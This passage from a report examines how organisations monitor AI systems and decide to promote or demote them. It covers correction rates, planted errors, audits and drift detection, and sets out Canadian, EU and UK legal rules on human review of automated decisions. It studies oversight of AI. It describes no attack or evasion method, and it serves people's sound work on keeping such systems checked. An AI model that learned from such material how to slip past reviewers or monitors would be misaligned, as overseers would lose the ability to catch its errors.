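The main objection to all these rules is that a falling correction rate may only mean that reviewers have become less careful. Suppose a system makes 100 errors in 1,000 items and reviewers catch 80 of them, a correction rate of 8%. A year later the rate is 3%. The system may now make about 38 errors, with reviewers still catching 80% of them, or it may still make 100, with reviewers catching only 30. The promotion rule doesn't distinguish between these cases, although in the second the number of missed errors has risen from 20 to 70. Weber and Taneja acknowledge the problem and recommend monitoring the reviewers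 too.

Corrections can also make a system look worse than it is. At T-Tech, 37.2% of rejected suggestions involved only operators' preferences or optional steps. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests recording what people changed, because fixing punctuation is different from changing which live system an action affects. It also compares approvals with later results. If people approve more of an agent's work unchanged while rollbacks rise, the agent should not be promoted.

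Planted errors measure reviewers' attention directly. Suppose a team hides 40 known errors in a month's work, and reviewers catch 24 of them, or 60%. If reviewers also correct 30 real errors, the system probably made about 50. With only 40 planted errors, the number of real errors could be from about 41 to 67. Someone has to write convincing errors, reviewers spend time on them, and the team must remove any missed ones before they take effect. Planted errors that are too obvious make reviewers seem more careful than they are. Bara expects that teams under pressure, which need such checks most, may drop them first.

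In a blind second review, another person decides the same items without seeing the system's answer or the first reviewer's decision. Suppose the first reviewer corrected 30 errors and the second finds 25, including 15 of the same ones. The first reviewer caught 60% of the errors the second found, which suggests that the 30 corrected errors are about 60% of the total, again giving an estimate of about 50. This method uses real errors, but it doubles the reading for those items and requires an expert to settle disagreements. If both reviewers miss the same difficult errors, the estimate will be too low.

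An audit sample of accepted items estimates how many errors got past both the system and the reviewer. Bara suggests that teams without past data start by checking 20% of the output. The number of items checked matters more than the percentage. A fifth of 100 items is 20, and finding no errors in those still allows an error rate of up to 14%. A fifth of 10,000 is 2,000, which takes much more work to check, but finding no errors in those would lower the limit to 0.15%. A team should therefore base its sample size on the error rate it needs to detect.

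### Demotion triggers and drift detection

A promotion test cannot also show when a system should be demoted. In Bhardwaj's test, an agent whose score reaches 20 stays certified whatever happens next. In a check of the software, a certified agent stayed certified through 340 failures in a row. Demotion therefore needs its own triggers, and the proposals include several.

- Bara demotes a system immediately after a critical error, or when its error rate exceeds the limit for two consecutive cycles. A shortage of reviewers is also grounds for demotion, and any team member can order one without approval.
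- Malik lowers an agent's level for one category of incident when failures in that category pass a limit. If failures rise across all categories, the whole system can go back to giving advice.
- Weber and Taneja demote a skill automatically when its correction rate is too high or the requests are too unfamiliar.
- *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI in computer operations, returns a system to shadow mode when its unsupported actions increase or the monitoring data it depends on changes.

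Demotion must also cover work already under way. In another of Shajari's examples, a trading order is waiting in a queue when new evidence lowers the agent's limit. The system has to check the order again just before it takes effect, because the earlier approval no longer applies.

Correction rates are a poor trigger at the highest tier, where people step in only for exceptions and so make few corrections even if the system gets worse. The team can instead run the betting test in reverse on an audit sample. Each error multiplies the score by three, each right answer multiplies it by about 0.89, and a score of 20 triggers an alarm. If accuracy falls from 95% to 85%, the alarm comes after about 40 audited items on average. The score must restart at 1 whenever it drops below that, or months of good answers would delay the alarm. With these restarts, a false alarm will eventually happen.

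Other methods look for drift without waiting for anyone to check the answers. Bhardwaj and colleagues compare the mix of an agent's recent actions with the mix in a reference session. If an agent that mostly read files now mostly edits them, the difference shows up quickly. The change may be harmless, so a person still has to find out whether the agent's work has got worse.

Average scores can hide drift. In the Digital Apprentice pilot, requests on a new topic lowered the average quality score only from 0.957 to 0.930, but the score for giving a clear and realistic next step was 0.770. T-Tech groups customer requests by issue for a similar reason. When problems appear in one group, only that group returns to the stage at which operators approve the AI's suggestions.

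### How fast to demote

Bara recommends promoting an AI system slowly and demoting it quickly. He suggests at least three cycles of good results before the first promotion, five before the second and eight before the third. He reasons that organisations under pressure to produce more tend to delegate too much, too early.

Failing to demote a system that has got worse can cost more than reviewing a good one needlessly, which can justify demoting on weaker evidence than promotion requires. Suppose a system handles 1,000 items a week, reviewers would catch all its errors, and each missed error costs as much as 20 reviews. If the error rate has risen to 15%, a week without review saves 1,000 reviews but lets through 150 errors, which cost as much as 3,000 reviews, for a net loss of 2,000 reviews. If the error rate is still 2%, a week of review uses 1,000 reviews to prevent 20 errors, which would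 have cost as much as 400, for a net loss of 600. The organisation should therefore demote the system once it thinks the chance that the error rate has risen to 15% is above about 23%.

If an error is only as bad as having to do eight reviews, the losses become 200 and 840, and the organisation should instead wait until it is 81% sure. The calculation also assumes that people are more accurate than the system. The Bureau's coders were less accurate than its model, so sending them more reports could have increased the number of errors.

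Fast demotion combined with slow promotion can also keep a good system out of use. Suppose a team audits 20 items per cycle and demotes the system if it finds three or more errors. A system with a steady 5% error rate would trigger a false alarm about once every 13 cycles. If it then needed eight cycles to regain its level, it would spend about 38% of its time demoted. Requiring two bad cycles in a row, as Bara does for ordinary errors, cuts that share to about 4%, but when the problem is real, the errors continue for at least one more cycle.

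Running a larger audit after an alarm, before deciding whether to demote the system, removes some of this trade-off. With 100 items instead of 20, a system with a 5% error rate would produce about five errors and one with a 20% rate about 20, which is usually enough to tell them apart within a cycle. This works only when the harm from waiting is small and reversible. After a critical error, the team should demote the system before investigating.

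## Laws that limit the handover: Canada, the EU and the UK

Organisations usually write their own rules for giving an AI system more authority, but for some decisions the law requires human involvement however good the system's record is. In 2019 Canada introduced one of the first binding rules of this kind, the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which applies only to federal bodies. Arnold, Piovesan and colleagues (2026) report in *Canada Trends and Developments* that a proposed general AI law lapsed when parliament dissolved before the 2025 election.

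According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies to about 97 institutions, though not to the Canada Revenue Agency. It covers any software that replaces or assists an official's judgement in a decision about someone's rights, privileges or interests, even if an official makes the final decision. The software need not be AI, so the directive would probably cover a system like MiDAS. It would not cover a program that only applies a clear legal limit, such as a minimum age. The directive applies to pilots that affect real clients, but not to shadow tests.

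### How a system gets its level

Before launch, the department answers 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points in total. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* converts the score into a percentage and places the system on one of four levels.

The government last amended the directive in June 2025. In the table below, the scores and peer review duties come from current guidance. The other rows come from the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a consultation draft of those amendments, so details may differ from the final text.

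| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Outside review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts, two independent reports |
| Notice to clients | Plain-language notice | Plain-language notice | Notice that also points to the published explanation | Notice that also points to the published explanation |
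| Explanation | General account of the system | Also reasons for each refusal | Also reasons for each refusal | Also reasons for each refusal |
| Final decision | System may decide | System may decide | A person | A person |
| Approval to operate | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* already required a person to make the final decision at Levels III and IV.

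Testing and monitoring duties are the same at every level. Departments must test the data and the model for bias before launch, and the draft added a test for accuracy. The draft also required departments to record complaints and human overrides and use them to correct the system. Neither version sets a minimum accuracy.

The level depends on more than a system's effect on people. Questions about that effect carry 52 of the 169 points, and questions about data carry 55. A system that scored all 52 points for its effects would still need about 34 from elsewhere to reach Level III. A system with such serious effects would probably collect many other points, but it might not. Departments must also choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know the answer to a question, so not knowing about a risk can lower the level.

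Accuracy affects the score only indirectly. The questionnaire covers how the system performs for different groups of clients, and a department can cite accuracy when it argues that an effect is small. But a better test result alone does not allow the department to remove the officer from a Level III system. The department would have to complete a new assessment and get a lower score.

Good safeguards can lower the score. A system with 95 risk points, or 56%, is on Level III. If the department also earns at least 60 of the 75 points available for measures such as consultation, audit trails and privacy assessments, the tool deducts 15% of the risk score. That leaves about 81 points, or 48%, which puts the system on Level II. An officer then no longer has to make the final decision, although the system is no more accurate than before.

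### One system at four levels

Canada's employment insurance programme recalculates a claim when new information arrives. This produces about 300,000 items a year, and produced more than 1.7 million during the pandemic. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes a model that predicts whether the benefit rate on an old claim would rise, fall or stay the same. The programme closes the items where the model predicts no change, and officers concentrate on the rest. Staff check a random sample of the claims predicted not to change, and an officer recalculates a claim if the client asks about their file.

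The department used an older version of the questionnaire, which gave the system 30 points and placed it on Level I. Questions about data contributed 18 of those points, and questions about the impact on people only nine. Scores from different versions are hard to compare. For example, an assessment for an employment insurance backlog reached Level II with only 27 points, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*.

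To justify rating the economic impact as "little to no impact", the department wrote that the model correctly identifies claims with no change at a rate of 90%. If that is recall, the model sends the other 10% of unchanged claims to officers unnecessarily. If it is precision, one in ten closed items should have led to a change. Out of 100,000 closed items, 10,000 would be wrong, and some of the claimants affected would be owed money.

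The duties on this system would grow with its level.

- At Level I, the department can close items automatically. No outside expert has to check the system, or the answers that put it on Level I.
- At Level II, at least one expert would review the system and confirm its level. The department would also have to give reasons to anyone it refused.
- At Level III, an officer would have to make the final decision on every item, which would remove much of the saving.
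- At Level IV, a second expert would write a separate report, and the Treasury Board would have to approve the system.

When the department made its assessment, Level I did not require notice to clients. A client who does not know that software closed an item has little reason to ask about it, so the random checks matter more than the promise to respond to enquiries. The 2024 draft extended the notice requirement to Level I.

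Departments can also keep more work with people than the directive requires. The immigration department, IRCC, rated its visitor visa system Level II, according to *CIMM* (2023), its reply to a parliamentary question. That level allows the system to make final decisions, but IRCC uses it only to approve the eligibility of routine applications. Officers then check whether the person is admissible and make the final decision (IRCC, *Uses of technology across the department*). The system never refuses an application or recommends refusal, as IRCC (2022) announced when it extended the system to all overseas applications. A mistaken refusal could keep a family apart, while applicants are not harmed if the system approves their eligibility by mistake. Software makes the final decision on some electronic travel authorisations, but only to approve them.

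### When a score counts as a decision

In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone if these have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. An organisation may automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

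An organisation could try to avoid these duties by having an employee sign off on whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice limited this in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells banks scores that estimate how likely people are to repay. SCHUFA argued that the banks made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it, which the legal scholar De Cooman describes as relying on it exclusively or almost exclusively. Without this ruling, the duties might have applied to neither company, because a person would have made the decision at the bank and the agency would have made no decision.

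Heavy reliance is hard to prove from refusals alone, because staff who rarely depart from the score may agree with it. How staff act when an applicant's file contradicts the score would be better evidence. In the SCHUFA case, the German court had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time.

The Court of Justice ruled on automated decisions again in February 2025, when it decided what organisations must tell the people affected. Rödl & Partner's *France* notes that courts have to balance people's right to this information against companies' trade secrets.

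### Oversight duties that do not apply yet

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. Under Article 14, companies must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them. The people overseeing a system must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output. Awareness may not be enough, since instructions did not reliably prevent this bias in experiments. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

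Article 14 was due to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed this, according to the National Law Review. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that companies were meant to have technical standards and guidelines before the duties began.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Canada's directive, amended June 2025 | Applies |
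| GDPR, Article 22 | Applies |
| AI Act, Article 14: stand-alone high-risk systems | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 14: high-risk AI built into products | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |
| UK rules under the 2025 Act | Apply since 5 February 2026 |

*Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms the 2027 date. The bans that took effect on 2 December 2026 cover AI-generated intimate images and child abuse material, so they have little effect on handovers.

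De Cooman asks how Article 14 will interact with Article 22. If a bank's staff genuinely oversee a credit system, its decisions may no longer count as solely automated, and applicants could lose their Article 22 rights and have to rely on the quality of the oversight instead.

### The UK's looser rule

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. The change applies to decisions from 5 February 2026, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* reports that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, describes the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

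An online lender in the UK can now let software refuse loans without showing that a contract, a law or the applicant's consent allows it. The lender still needs an ordinary legal ground for using the data. It must also tell applicants about the decision, let them comment, give them access to a person who can intervene, and let them contest the result. Strict limits remain on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, according to Wiggin's *Automated decision-making*. The Data Protection Act 2018 has a parallel rule for the police and other law enforcement bodies, under *Automated individual decision-making* (2018). Under that rule, a legal effect makes a decision significant only if the effect is adverse.

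The new rule relies more on people to challenge decisions. In Michigan, only about 7% of fraud findings were appealed. If UK borrowers challenged wrongful refusals at the same rate, about 930 of every 1,000 would stand, however carefully a person reviewed the challenges. Auditing a sample of decisions could find unchallenged errors, but the right to challenge a decision does not require such an audit.

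### What counts as meaningful review

The UK Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. EU data protection authorities had already adopted a similar test in guidelines on Article 22. Under those guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, consider all the relevant data, and make more than a token gesture.

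The ICO's position is similar. A person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and must have the authority to change it, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. An employee who closes a case within seconds, as happened in Michigan, would be unlikely to meet this requirement. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) acknowledges that employers and other organisations apply it inconsistently. The ICO opened a consultation on detailed guidance in March 2026.

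These tests apply to each decision. Suppose a lender sends applications with low confidence scores to staff and lets software decide the other 65%. Those software decisions are solely automated, even if staff review the rest carefully. Checking a random sample of them a month later does not change this, because they have already taken effect.

### Does a required human decision protect people?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies and found that they rely on people to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which the evidence suggests people do badly. Requiring human oversight can then do harm, because it gives an agency a reason to adopt a system it would otherwise have rejected and lets the agency and the supplier blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

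Suppose an agency will accept errors in at most 5% of decisions, and a system gets 10% wrong. The agency would have to reject the system if it worked alone. With a reviewer who is expected to catch 80% of the errors, the expected error rate falls to 2% and the agency can approve the system. But if the reviewer catches only 20%, the actual rate is 8%, so the oversight rule has led the agency to use a system that exceeds its limit.

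Green would require agencies to show, before launch, that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that the planned oversight works. Green would also let the public then examine the plan and reject it. Canada's directive requires some of this. Outside experts review systems from Level II upwards, and departments publish the results. At Levels III and IV a human must make the decision, but the directive doesn't require evidence that officers catch the system's errors.

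One reply is that accuracy is only part of the purpose. Celeste and De Gregorio, in *Digital Humanism*, argue that the GDPR's rules protect human autonomy and dignity, which should outrank efficiency. On this view, a person who loses a benefit is owed a hearing even if the hearing rarely changes the result. This is a good reason to have someone listen to the person affected, but it does little to justify having an officer approve a screen of recommendations without speaking to anyone.

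Another response to poor human review is to improve it. Some scholars would make organisations responsible for designing, documenting and answering for human involvement, instead of leaving each person to claim it as a right. They would also set standards for reviewers' competence. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions use personal data, has a similar view. Its September 2025 report identifies flawed assumptions about human oversight and recommends practical safeguards, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

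This reply is convincing where the reviewer can get information that the system doesn't have, as Australian staff could before Robodebt. It is weaker where the reviewer sees only the system's own data and has a minute for each case. More training might help such a reviewer, but the agency would need to test this, for example by planting known errors among the cases. The legal tests of authority, competence and timing establish that a reviewer could have corrected a mistake, but they don't measure how often reviewers do.
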